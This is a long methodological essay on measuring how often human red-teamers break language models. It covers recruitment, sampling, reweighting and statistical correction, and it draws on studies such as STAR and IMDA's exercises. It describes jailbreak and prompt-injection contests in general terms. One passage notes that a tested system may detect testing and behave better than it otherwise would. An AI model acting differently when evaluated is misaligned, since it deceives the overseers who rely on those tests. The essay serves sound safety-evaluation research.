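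All 20 participants had experienced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul. Many South Koreans regard students and graduates of these universities as less capable than those from the capital's prestigious ones. The researchers chose this stereotype partly because it passes for a fair judgement of merit, which makes it easy for outsiders to overlook. One participant, who had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, asked ChatGPT to imagine such a parent gossiping about a tutor after an interview. ChatGPT wrote that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence, though the prompt had mentioned neither.

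Some answers sounded helpful but took discrimination for granted and advised people to overcome it by their own efforts. Participants consistently judged these harmful too. A tester who had never faced this prejudice might have passed them as sensible advice. No outsiders took part, so the study can't confirm that, and the researchers call for a direct comparison.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports a study at Google in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations, trying to make a chatbot break particular rules. The plan was to split attacks on a demographic group evenly between members of that group and outsiders. Members and outsiders did not differ significantly in how often they succeeded.

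The two groups differed more as judges. Members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper's text gives 30% but a table gives 39%. The table also lists 41% for each of the two rules separately, so the real gap is probably nearer five percentage points than 15. The gap was statistically significant for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% against 41%).

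These results support having affected people judge the answers more than they support the claim that only affected people can provoke harmful ones. Even the evidence on judging is weak for stereotypes, which the Korean study examined. Insider knowledge could still matter more in South Korea, because Weidinger and colleagues tested stereotypes about race and gender, which outsiders are more likely to know. An exercise without members of the affected group may therefore report too low a rate because its judges miss harm, even if its attackers are as effective as group members would be.

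The gap is much larger in what testers talk about. Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with those from exercises run by Anthropic and at the hacker conference DEF CON, and with real conversations that users had flagged for bad model behavior. They sorted all of the conversations into 20 clusters by similarity. Two clusters, one about advice and recommendations and the other about image analysis and software, contain 44% of the flagged conversations (1,380 of 3,165) but only 0.9% of the red-team conversations (100 of 11,626).

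Red-teamers thus paid almost no attention to the kinds of conversation that produced nearly half of the users' complaints. Some of those complaints may concern useless answers rather than dangerous ones. Differences in writing style may also have influenced the clusters, and the testers in *STAR* couldn't upload documents, as users of real products often can. Even so, more skilled attackers probably wouldn't close this gap, because most of the missing conversations weren't attacks. Field testing would be a better way to find these failures.

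### What a failed attack is worth

If a red team finds nothing, the developer will want to present this as evidence that the system is safe. Kaur shows how to calculate the strength of that evidence. That strength depends on how differently the testers' procedure performs against safe and unsafe systems, and we can learn little about that difference from a high success rate alone. Kaur works at the security company APIsec, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

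The calculation starts with two hypotheses, that the system is unsafe and that its risk is acceptable. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds if the system is unsafe, and *q*₀ the probability that it succeeds if the system is safe. The chances that it fails are then 1 − *q*₁ and 1 − *q*₀. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

(1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀).

Suppose the procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign is then one-ninth as likely against an unsafe system as against a safe one (0.1 ÷ 0.9). Someone who began with even odds should now put the odds that the system is unsafe at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Kaur expresses the strength of the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds. Since 2 to the power of 3.17 is about 9, this failed campaign provides about 3.17 bits.

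Now suppose the procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones. A failure multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.1 ÷ 0.15, or two-thirds, which is 0.58 bits of evidence for safety. Five independent failures multiply the odds by (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13, for a total of 2.92 bits. Five failed campaigns of this kind are therefore weaker evidence than one of the other kind, although both procedures break 90% of unsafe systems. If a procedure succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe systems, its failures would provide no evidence.

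Kaur also links the evidence to a release decision. A regulator who starts from even odds, and who considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, would need the odds that the system is unsafe to fall to 1 in 100 before releasing it. The table shows how many independent failures that would take. Its third row is an added example and the other rates are Kaur's, but all of them are hypothetical.

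| Procedure | Success against unsafe systems | Success against safe systems | Bits per failure | Failures needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective expert campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 3 |
| Expert campaign that breaks almost everything | 90% | 85% | 0.58 | 12 |
| Weaker but selective campaign | 40% | 1% | 0.72 | 10 |
| One prompt from a fixed list | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.0007 | 9,204 |

The last row strongly supports using skilled testers. When a failure is rare, a list of ordinary prompts must be enormous before a clean result means much, while a few good campaigns can be enough. But the second and third rows show that greater skill doesn't always help. The weaker team breaks fewer than half as many unsafe systems as the stronger one, but the failures it finds are better evidence that a system is unsafe, because it almost never breaks a safe one.

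A safe system can "fail" in this sense because its risk can be acceptable even if some attacks work. Given enough time, an expert may get almost any chatbot to produce something that a judge counts as harmful, as the 2025 agent contest suggests. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, a success is weak evidence of unacceptable risk, since it multiplies the odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06. Organisers can make a success stronger evidence by requiring a more serious failure or setting a time limit, provided that unsafe systems still fail the harder test.

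To use the formula, a developer has to estimate both success rates. The first requires a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. The red team attacks this model in the same way as the system under test, and its success rate is an estimate of *q*₁. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The estimate will be too high if the system under test detects that it is being tested and behaves better than the reference model did.

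The second rate is harder to estimate because the developer needs examples of systems whose risk really is acceptable. If an exact figure isn't available, a cautious upper limit on *q*₀ gives a lower limit on the strength of the evidence.

The composition of the pool also matters because the bits from separate failures can be added only if the failures are independent. Kaur requires each campaign to start afresh, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from earlier campaigns. Five people who learned the same methods from the same teacher may all fail for the same reason, and their failures would then add fewer bits than the formula gives.

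### Which pool each decision needs

Forecasting incidents takes more than a success rate from the right people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether anyone could use it. Reports also rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could achieve with conventional tools such as a web search. If 30% of testers could complete a harmful task with the model and 28% could without it, the model would raise the success rate by only two percentage points, however easily testers got past its safeguards.

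A fair comparison of products must meet the conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set out, and it needs testers who can break some of the products but not all of them. The testers' skills should resemble those of the attackers the buyer expects, because the gap between two products can change with the attackers' skill.

| Decision | What the decision-maker needs to know | Suitable pool | How a purely expert pool can mislead |
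|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing flaws | Which failures are possible | Experts with varied skills, members of affected groups and ordinary users | It misses failures outside the experts' experience |
| Setting a release threshold for severe misuse | How much effort a capable attacker would need | Several independent teams at least as skilled and well resourced as the expected attackers | It understates the risk if real attackers are better, and says little if the team also breaks safe systems |
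| Forecasting incidents | How often failures will occur in use, and how much harm they will add | Attackers and ordinary users in realistic proportions, with field testing for accidents | It overstates deliberate failures and misses accidental ones |
| Comparing products | How the products differ under the same conditions | The same or equivalent testers for every product, with skills like those of the expected attackers | It produces a tie, or a gap that doesn't hold for other attackers |

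## How should testers be recruited and assigned if the aim is a rate?

An organiser who wants a rate has to control who takes part, which systems they attack and when they stop. Red-team exercises usually leave these choices to the participants. Survey researchers and medical trialists handle similar problems with stratified sampling and random assignment, and both methods work here too. Several of the exercises described so far use some of the steps below, but none uses them all.

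### Define the population, then recruit by group

Suppose a bank wants to know how often deliberate attacks on its customer-service chatbot will expose another customer's data. Before recruiting testers, it should write down whose attacks it wants to measure and what counts as one attempt. It might count attacks by customers in the chatbot's first year, and treat each conversation of up to ten messages as one attempt. Without these definitions, nobody could tell whether a pool of testers was biased, though the definitions don't remove any bias by themselves.

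Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) similarly advises designers to start with a threat model that identifies the people involved. One of its examples involves attackers who know something about the system, and another involves ordinary users with no legal training who ask a chatbot for legal advice. Measuring a rate for the second group would require field testing, as in NIST's ARIA programme. The rest of this design is for deliberate attacks.

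The bank then recruits ordinary customers, hobbyists and professional testers separately, with a target number for each group. This stratified sampling stops the keenest volunteers from determining the mix. If professionals made up 1% of the population, a random sample of 400 people would include only about four of them. Recruiting 20 or 30 gives a usable estimate for that group, which the bank can later weight by the group's share of the population.

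Self-selection within each group remains a problem. Customers who agree to attack a chatbot for an hour are probably more confident with computers than those who decline. The bank can limit this bias by inviting customers at random, paying enough to attract people with no interest in hacking, and recording how many refuse.

Organisers can recruit testers beyond the usual volunteers. In a US Department of Defense pilot, more than 200 people, including clinical providers and healthcare analysts, tested language models for use in military medicine, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). The pilot's headline result, 800 vulnerabilities, is still a count rather than a rate.

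### Measure skill before the exercise

Separating experts from novices helps only if most testers are put in the right group. Recruiters can look at education, career experience, research record and reputation, but CSET calls these signals noisy, and self-ratings are noisy too. Suppose experts succeed on 20% of attempts and novices on 2%. If 30% of the supposed experts are really novices and 10% of the supposed novices are really experts, the measured rates will be 14.6% and 3.8%, so a tenfold difference will look less than fourfold.

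A screening task reduces this error. Everyone gets the same instructions and half an hour to attack a practice chatbot, and the organisers sort people into groups by score. The practice chatbot should differ from the one under test, or the screening will also train people for the real exercise. Several short tasks are better than one long one because one lucky guess matters less.

Organisers should use the scores to group testers by skill and keep the weak performers in the pool, because removing them would produce an expert pool again. Scores from randomly invited customers also give a rough estimate of how common each skill level is among the bank's customers, which can't be estimated from job titles.

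### Assign the targets and fix the effort

If the bank is testing several versions of its chatbot, it should assign people to versions at random within each skill group. This spreads strong testers across the versions, so differences in results are unlikely to come from differences between testers. Hiding the versions' names keeps testers' expectations from affecting how hard they try. Hiding names isn't enough if testers can choose their version, because they will soon notice which one is easiest to break and stay with it.

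Testers should also all make the same number of attempts, whether or not the early ones succeed. This stops heavy contributors from having extra weight, and it prevents the error that arises when testers stop at their first success. Suppose every attempt has a 10% chance of success and each tester continues until they succeed. A tester who succeeds on the first try has a personal success rate of 100%, and one who succeeds on the second has a rate of 50%. The average of these personal rates is about 26%, far above the true 10%. With a fixed number of attempts, the average of the personal rates equals the pooled rate across all attempts, so the organiser doesn't have to choose between them.

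Five short conversations may be too few to show what professionals can do, since they often learn by probing. The bank could also give them a fixed number of hours for a longer campaign. It should report that result as a rate per campaign, separately from the rates per conversation.

Finally, the bank should log every attempt, including failed and abandoned ones, because they belong in the denominator of the success rate. The log should also show who dropped out, because the rate will rise if weak testers disappear from the data. CSET points out that a full log of prompts and responses allows detailed analysis, whereas a summary figure hides the variation between attempts and makes the result hard to verify.

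### Why finding flaws and estimating rates need separate phases

Prizes and the freedom to choose what to try help testers find flaws, because testers follow promising leads, abandon dead ends and reuse what works. But the number and kind of attempts then depend on earlier results, so the counts can't be used as rates.

Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of 1,000 ordinary attempts. One contestant then finds a template that works half the time and submits it 100 more times because each success earns points. The attack success rate rises from 2% to 6.4%, although the chatbot has not changed. If the rules had awarded points only for the first use of each template, the rate would have stayed close to 2%.

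Logging every attempt doesn't remove selection bias. Gray Swan counted every attempt in the 2025 agent contest, but participants chose their targets and competed for prizes.

An organiser can avoid the conflict by first running a discovery phase, in which testers compete for prizes and choose what to attempt. The developer fixes what it can, then freezes the system and the judging rules. In the estimation phase, new testers receive flat pay and make assigned attempts. Their tasks should reflect what attackers are likely to want. If the organiser chose only tasks on which the system had already failed, the estimated rate would be too high for attacks in general.

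With a small budget, the same people could both measure the rate and look for failures. Each person would first make the assigned attempts, which count towards the rate, and then join an open session with prizes. This saves recruitment costs, but failures found in the open session come too late to be fixed before the rate is measured.

### STAR's generated instructions

*STAR*, a 2024 study at Google, shows how organisers can direct testers without writing their attacks for them. Weidinger and colleagues created instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with random values. The instructions specified which rule the tester should try to make the chatbot break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment. For rules on hate speech or stereotypes, they also specified a group to target, defined by race, gender or both.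 The tester chose the topic and wording and decided when to stop. Testers were paid for their time, so they gained nothing by rushing.

The instructions moved effort to the intended topics. In Weidinger and colleagues' comparison, the two clusters on gender stereotypes and racism, out of 20, held 42% of the *STAR* conversations, compared with 6% of those from Anthropic's earlier exercise and 3% of those from DEF CON. Attacks were also spread fairly evenly over the demographic groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, for whom the researchers couldn't recruit enough participants.

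The evidence that *STAR* covered a wider range of topics is weaker. Weidinger and colleagues judged from a plot that its conversations were not tightly clustered. But in their own counts, the three largest clusters held 56% of the *STAR* conversations, compared with 52% for Anthropic's exercise and 43% for DEF CON. Some concentration is unsurprising because the instructions focused on a few rules. The main gain was control over where testers directed their effort.

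Random combinations also made the results easier to analyse. The chatbot was no more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about one race or gender than another, but it was more likely to do so for some combinations of the two. For instance, it was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. If testers had chosen their own targets, differences in skill and habits between the testers who chose each group could have produced the same pattern.

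Matching attackers to the targeted group made no significant difference to their success. Group members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for outsiders, and to break any rule in 41%, compared with 35%. An organiser who can recruit only a few people from an affected group should therefore probably use them as judges first, because matching made more difference to judging than to attacking.

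These success rates describe *STAR*'s participants, who all lived in the United States and attacked the chatbot only in English. The study didn't sort them by attacking skill or weight them to represent a population of attackers. Weidinger and colleagues say that specialists may find such instructions restrictive and could treat them as inspiration instead. Using the instructions that way would suit a discovery phase, but it would undo the random assignment that a rate requires.

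Later exercises have used similar elements one at a time. The 2026 study of prejudice against universities outside Seoul matched its testers to the harm. Two exercises in Singapore assigned topics or tasks and hid the models' identities, but assigned models by language support, not at random.

### Whom the public exercises reached

Organisers have also tried to widen the pool by inviting the public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises from 2024 that involved Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. One was the red-teaming part of ARIA, which was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. The organisers specifically invited specialists such as AI researchers, security professionals, lawyers and policymakers, so the open call probably still favoured people with relevant expertise.

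The next exercise took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. The organisers selected its testers from the 30 highest scorers in the first exercise, roughly the top 7% of those enrolled. The team may have had a broad spectrum of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines, as Kennedy and colleagues say, but it was not varied in skill, because the organisers had used the first exercise to screen out weaker testers.

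Accounts differ on how many testers took part at CAMLIS. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by *WIRED*, gives a figure of around 40 AI researchers and reports that they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards in two days. The full report was never released, as a participant confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025). The 139 is a count of methods, and the number of attempts has not been published.

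The third exercise, run with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), tested four language models for cultural bias. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries took part in person, and 308 people from seven countries joined online later. The 54 apparently included nine annotators, one per country, because IMDA's figure of about 30 successes per person works out to about 45 testers.

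IMDA says it invited mainly experts in culture and language, with little expectation that they would know how to evaluate a language model. But the mix varied by country. The University of Tokyo (2024) lists five organisations that supplied Japan's six participants, and three of those organisations specialise in AI. The exercise covered languages and cultures that most red-teaming misses, but recruited largely through institutions.

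IMDA's exercise can't support its conclusion that cultural bias is not uncommon in everyday use. IMDA told participants to write as ordinary users would, but they knew which biases to look for and earned points for finding them. They earned three points for a success with a single prompt but only one for a success that took three prompts, so it's unsurprising that 86.1% of the successes took a single prompt. The results do show that innocent-looking questions can produce biased answers.

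Another problem is that the published success rates count only responses that participants flagged as biased. Annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 responses flagged by the in-person experts and 1,887 of the 3,104 flagged by the online participants. Both shares are about 60%, but the two groups could still have differed in how often their attempts succeeded. If the experts had flagged one attempt in five and the online participants one in twenty, their success rates per attempt would have been about 12% and 3%.

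The comparison between languages is also doubtful. Annotators accepted 49.2% of the flagged responses in English and 67.2% of those in regional languages. IMDA staff judged the English responses, while an annotator from each country judged the others, so stricter judging in English could explain part of the gap. IMDA warns that the results are only indicative and that the prompts differed between models.

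A second exercise in January 2026 came closer to measuring a rate. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes how more than 80 people, nominated by institutes in 14 countries, tried to extract secret codes from applications built on two language models. They attacked the same seven applications in English and in a regional language, and IMDA calculated success rates from all attempts. Attacks that exploit how a model splits text into small units succeeded 52.5% of the time in regional languages and 21.6% in English. Social and cultural tricks succeeded less often in regional languages (26.3%) than in English (37.6%).

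These rates still depend on the exercise's rules. The first person to solve a task earned the most points, and participants had little reason to continue after finding a code. All participants had received hands-on training in attack methods, so the rates don't describe untrained users. Each country used only one of the two models for its regional language, which makes it hard to separate the effects of language and model. A future exercise could fix the number of attempts, assign both models at random wherever they support the language, and randomise which language each person attacks first.

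### How many people and how many attempts?

Suppose the bank expects a success rate of about 3% and wants to estimate it to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. If attempts were independent, it would need

1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,120 attempts.

Attempts by the same person are not independent, so the bank has to multiply this number by the design effect. With a within-person correlation of 0.2 and 20 attempts each, the design effect is 4.8, and the bank needs about 5,370 attempts by 268 people. With five attempts each, the design effect is 1.8, and the bank needs about 2,010 attempts by 402 people, which is 134 more people but over 3,300 fewer attempts.

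The better choice depends on what people and attempts cost. *STAR*'s participants spent 1,614 hours attacking and 1,622 hours annotating to produce 8,360 conversations, or about 23 minutes of work per conversation. At an assumed $20 an hour, that is about $8 per attempt. Suppose it also costs $40 to recruit, screen and train each person:

| Attempts per person | People | Total attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
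| 1 | 1,120 | 1,120 | $53,700 |
| 5 | 402 | 2,010 | $32,200 |
| 10 | 313 | 3,130 | $37,600 |
| 20 | 268 | 5,370 | $53,700 |
| 100 | 233 | 23,250 | $195,000 |

The cheapest number of attempts per person is

√(cost per person ÷ cost per attempt × (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the within-person correlation. Here it is √(5 × 4), or between four and five. Professionals cost more to recruit, so the formula would favour more attempts from each of them. But no number of attempts can bring the required number of people below 224, which is 0.2 times the 1,120 independent attempts, before rounding.

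The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that the bank should check in a small pilot. At a correlation of 0.05, 109 people making 20 attempts each would be enough. At 0.2, even an exercise as large as *STAR* would just miss the target. Its 225 testers averaged 37 conversations each, so its 8,360 conversations would give only about as much information as 1,020 independent ones.

These numbers are for one system and one group of testers. Estimating the rates of three groups separately, each with the same precision, would take about three times as many attempts if their success rates were similar. The bank can accept a rougher estimate for a small group if it mainly wants the overall rate. For example, if professionals succeed on 20% of attempts, testing 22 of them with five attempts each would estimate their rate to within about ten percentage points. If professionals make 1% of real attacks,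 a ten-point error in their rate changes the overall rate by only 0.1 points.

### Judging, welfare and missing attackers

Judging can cost as much as attacking, as it did in *STAR*. IMDA found annotation the most difficult part of its 2024 exercise. At GRT 2, a public red-teaming event, judges worked through the weekend to assess every submitted report by hand, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*. Measuring a rate adds to this work, because someone also has to check the attempts that nobody reported as successful. To save money, judges could read all the reported successes and a random tenth of the other attempts, then multiply the number of unreported successes they find in that tenth by ten.

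Random assignment also raises an ethical problem, since it can require people to write or read abuse aimed at their own group. Weidinger and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics committee, paid at least a living wage, and provided breaks and ways to opt out. Organisers should let people skip a distressing task without losing pay. They should also record who skips what, because if the people best able to recognise a harm tend to avoid it, the remaining attempts are no longer a random sample. For dangerous information or private data, organisers can use harmless substitutes such as IMDA's secret codes. The resulting rate applies only to the substitute, since a chatbot may guard real data better or worse.

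Real attackers are the hardest group to sample. Nobody has a list of future attackers, and those who accepted an invitation would probably behave differently from those who refused. Professional testers can match the skills, tools and time that the bank expects attackers to have, but not their motives. The bank can therefore measure how often people with a given level of skill succeed after a given amount of effort. It would have to use other evidence to estimate how many real attackers have that skill and would make that effort.

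## Can results from a skewed pool be corrected afterwards?

Organisers often learn only after an exercise that experts made most of the attempts. If their records show who made each attempt, they can still correct for this. The simplest correction is reweighting, which counts each group of testers according to its share of the target population instead of its share of the pool.

### Reweighting a lopsided exercise

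Suppose experts made 400 attempts on a chatbot and succeeded 120 times, while novices made 100 attempts and succeeded three times. The raw success rate is 123 out of 500, or 24.6%. To reweight it, the organiser takes the two groups' own rates, 30% and 3%, and combines them in a weighted sum that uses each group's share of attempts in the population. If experts make 1% of those attempts, the weighted rate is

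0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 3% = 3.27%.

If experts make 10% of them, it is 5.7%. The raw rate is therefore four to eight times too high, depending on which share is right.

The correction makes the estimate much less precise, because it then depends almost entirely on the novices. At an expert share of 1%, each novice attempt counts 396 times as much as an expert attempt. The novices succeeded in three of 100 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%. Even if the experts' rate were exactly 30%, the weighted rate could therefore lie between about 0.9% and 8.7%. By the usual formula for unequal weights, the 500 attempts contain about as much information as 102 equally weighted ones.

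The same 500 attempts would have given a more precise estimate if novices had made 400 of them and experts 100. With 12 novice successes and 30 expert successes, each group's success rate would be unchanged, but the weighted rate would lie between about 1.8% and 5.4%.

All these intervals assume that attempts are independent. If ten novices made ten attempts each, and the within-person correlation were 0.2, their 100 attempts would provide only as much information as about 36 independent ones. The upper end of the novices' interval would then rise from 8.5% to about 15%.

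### What reweighting takes for granted

Reweighting works only if the pool contains every group that matters. Suppose 5% of attempts in the population come from people unlike either the experts or the novices in the pool. Their success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anything from 3.1% to 8.1%, before accounting for sampling error.

The organiser also needs a sound measure of skill. If one expert had signed up as a novice and made ten attempts at the experts' usual rate, that person would account for all three successes recorded for novices. The real novices would have succeeded in none of their 90 attempts, and correcting the label would lower the weighted rate from 3.27% to 0.3%. The raw rate would not change, because it doesn't depend on how testers are labelled.

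The population shares have to come from outside the exercise. In this example, every extra percentage point of expert share adds 0.27 points to the weighted rate. Even a skill test given to randomly chosen customers wouldn't measure how many attacks each kind of customer would make.

The hardest condition to check is that the testers in each group resemble the people in that group who did not take part. Novices who volunteer to attack a chatbot may be more curious or more stubborn than novices in general. If volunteers succeed twice as often as other novices would, the correct rate for novices is 1.5% and the overall rate is 1.8%. Analysts could not detect this from the exercise's own data, because the people who did not take part made no attempts.

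None of the exercises described so far reweighted its success rate to match a population of attackers, so the method remains a proposal for human red-teaming. Pollsters routinely reweight their results, and their experience suggests some caution.

### Why a large sample can still mislead

More volunteers don't make up for self-selection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows this with a formula for the error of any sample average:

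sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × *σ*.

Here *f* is the share of the population in the data, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. The term *ρ* measures selection bias. It is the correlation between being in the data and having the outcome (not the within-person correlation). The formula is exact regardless of why some people are in the data and others aren't, provided the recorded outcomes are right, since a judge's mistakes are a separate source of error.

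Random sampling keeps *ρ* very close to zero, and closer still in larger populations. Self-selection doesn't guarantee this. From a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so. By a rough and generous count, only about 1% of eligible voters answered polls. At that rate, even this small correlation corresponds to a response rate of 0.95% among Trump's supporters and 1.05% among everyone else. In a tied race, the polls would have put him at 47.5%.

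That 1% is about 2.3 million people, but with this correlation their answers are about as accurate as those of 400 people chosen at random. The true margin of error is about five percentage points, while the usual formula gives 0.06. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the paradox comes from error bars that count only sampling error.

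The same arithmetic applies to a large public red-team exercise if we treat its attempts as a sample of all the attempts people might make. Suppose a population of 10 million attempts has a true success rate of 3%, and an open contest collects 100,000 of them. Attempts that would succeed have a 1.28% chance of being in the contest, and the others have a 0.99% chance, so the correlation is again about 0.005. The success rate in the contest would be 3.85%, with a margin of error of ±0.12 percentage points, and the true rate would be far outside that range. The 100,000 attempts would estimate the true rate about as accurately as 404 random ones. That number would still be about 404 if both the population and the contest were ten times as large.

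Small exercises have wide margins of error, which may include the true rate even when the estimate is off. If the bias is large enough, the true rate falls outside the margin. In the invented exercise, the raw rate is 24.6%, with a margin of about ±3.8 points. If the true rate is 3.27%, the raw rate is off by more than 21 points. A single attempt chosen at random from the population would have a smaller typical error, about 18 points, even though it could only produce an estimate of 0% or 100%.

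According to Meng, weighting often reduces the error but doesn't remove the problem. Unequal weights multiply the middle term of the formula, by about 2.2 in the invented exercise, so weighting helps only if it shrinks the correlation by a larger factor. It could easily do so here, where the two groups differ tenfold. But the weights are usually estimates, and a group that rarely takes part gets a huge weight, so a small mistake about that group can dominate the result.

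Meng could calculate the size of the bias because the election eventually showed how people had voted. Developers have no comparably complete record for checking red-teaming results. They can compare a forecast with the incidents they later detect in their service logs, but they will miss some incidents. Meng's measure of data quality also applies only to averages. Defining one for a population's maximum is an open problem, so a developer can't use the formula to calculate how far its red team falls short of the best attacker in the world.

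### Separating skill from weakness

Reweighting puts testers into a few groups and treats everyone in a group as equal. A multilevel model instead estimates the skill of each tester and the weakness of each system at the same time. Its basic form is the formula behind chess ratings. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) applies it to language models that solve programming problems, and replacing the solver with a tester and the problem with a system gives

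probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((system's rating − tester's rating) ÷ 400)).

A tester whose rating equals the system's succeeds half the time, and each additional 400 rating points multiplies the tester's odds of success by ten. In the invented exercise, the experts' odds of success are 120 to 280 and the novices' are 3 to 97. The experts' odds are about 14 times as high, which corresponds to a rating gap of roughly 460 points.

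The model can then estimate success rates for groups that didn't test a particular chatbot. Suppose only experts attacked a second chatbot and succeeded on 10% of attempts (odds of 1 to 9). If novices' odds are again 14 times lower, they would succeed about 0.8% of the time. Because the novices had only three successes on the first chatbot, the factor of 14 could be anything from about 4 to 45, which gives a predicted success rate of about 0.25% to 2.5%.

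The prediction also assumes that skill multiplies the odds by the same factor on every system. Counts from the 2026 jailbreak leaderboard give this a little support. As a ratio of shares, the expert's advantage over random choice was 12 on Grok 4.5 and 26 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. As a ratio of odds, it was about 50 on Grok and 47 on Gemini. The similarity of the odds ratios could partly be luck, since only 18 of the random combinations worked on Gemini, and both ratios describe universal jailbreaks by one expert. Still, the counts suggest odds would be a better scale than percentages for extrapolating an expert's advantage from one system to another.

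The model is "multilevel" because it treats the testers' skills as draws from a common distribution, which pulls extreme results based on little data towards the average. Suppose novices succeed 3% of the time on average, with a within-person correlation of 0.2. In a simple version of the model, a novice with one success in two attempts gets an estimated rate of 19%, not 50%. A novice with 50 successes in 100 attempts gets 48%, because that record is hard to explain by luck.

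A statistical model can separate the testers' skill from the weakness of two systems only if some testers attacked both. The model also can't estimate how many skilled people the population contains, so the organiser still needs population shares to turn its results into an overall rate. If testers choose targets for reasons the model leaves out, such as a tip from a friend that one system is easy to break, its estimates will also be biased.

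Of the exercises described so far, Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study came closest to using this method on human testers. Its statistical model gave each worker a separate baseline, but the researchers used it to compare AI models, not to estimate a rate for the public.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports a related analysis in which language models attacked other language models. The researchers compared the attack success rates with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Stronger models were better attackers, with a rank correlation above 0.84 between test score and average success, and they were also harder to break. The researchers used these trends to forecast the success rate of a human attacker, to whom they assigned an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. A single test score is a crude measure of a person's skill at jailbreaking,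 and one fixed attacker doesn't represent a population, but the method does account for the capabilities of both the attacker and the target.

The gain from such a model also depends on how uneven the data are. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance knowledge, ranked 29 language models by ratings of this kind and by average accuracy. The ratings should be less sensitive to the mix of questions, but their correlation with average accuracy was 0.993. The method would probably matter more in a contest where people choose what to attack.

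The 2026 competition on indirect prompt injection would be a good place to try this kind of correction, because participants could switch freely between 13 models, but Dziemian and colleagues reported raw rates. They noticed that one person could submit many attempts with the same strategy, which would bias the success rate for each strategy. They kept the repeats because they didn't know the right way to remove them. One solution would be a multilevel model with a separate term for each participant, which would not require deleting data.

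### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

A corrected success rate still covers only the failures that the testers produced. Two older methods use repetition in the findings to estimate what the testers missed.

Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, compares the catches of two independent teams. Suppose the experts in the invented exercise worked as two teams, and a reviewer sorted their 120 successes into 30 kinds of flaw. One team found 24 kinds, the other found 20, and 14 kinds turned up in both lists. The second team thus found 14 of the first team's 24 flaws. If it found the same fraction of all the flaws, the total is

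24 × 20 ÷ 14 ≈ 34,

so about four kinds remain undiscovered.

The estimate will be too low if both teams learned the same tricks. If 18 kinds had turned up in both lists, the teams would have found 26 in all, and the formula would give a total of about 27, making the search look almost complete. If neither team includes a nurse or a Zulu speaker, the calculation leaves out flaws that only they would notice.

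The Good-Turing method estimates a probability instead of a count. Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes, according to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to fuzzing, the automatic testing of software with generated inputs. The method divides the number of flaws seen exactly once by the total number of observations to estimate the chance that the next observation will reveal a new flaw. If 12 of the experts' 30 kinds appeared only once, the chance that their next success is of a new kind is about 12 ÷ 120, or 10%, and the chance that their next attempt reveals a new kind is about 12 ÷ 400, or 3%.

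That 3% applies to experts. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) explain in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that the meaning of such a fraction depends on who or what produced the observations. For a fuzzer, it reflects how often random inputs hit a bug. If the observations are a fair sample of users' encounters with bugs, it reflects how people use the software. Red-teamers are neither a fuzzer nor a fair sample of users, so their results give the chance that another tester like them will find something new.

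Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas propose the fraction as an upper bound to guide the release of ordinary software, but it is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples of 25 encounters and 57% of samples of 50. The simulation also assumes that every observation is an encounter with some bug. If 3% of users meet any bug and 10% of bug reports concern new ones, about 0.3% of users will meet a new bug, so 10% is still an upper bound but a very loose one.

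One bug can hide another, because users can't reach the second until someone fixes the first. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that this doesn't undermine the bound, since only people who met the first bug could reach the hidden one. This seems reasonable for users who find bugs by accident. But an attacker who finds the usual route closed will look for another, so fixing one bug can lead more people to a hidden one.

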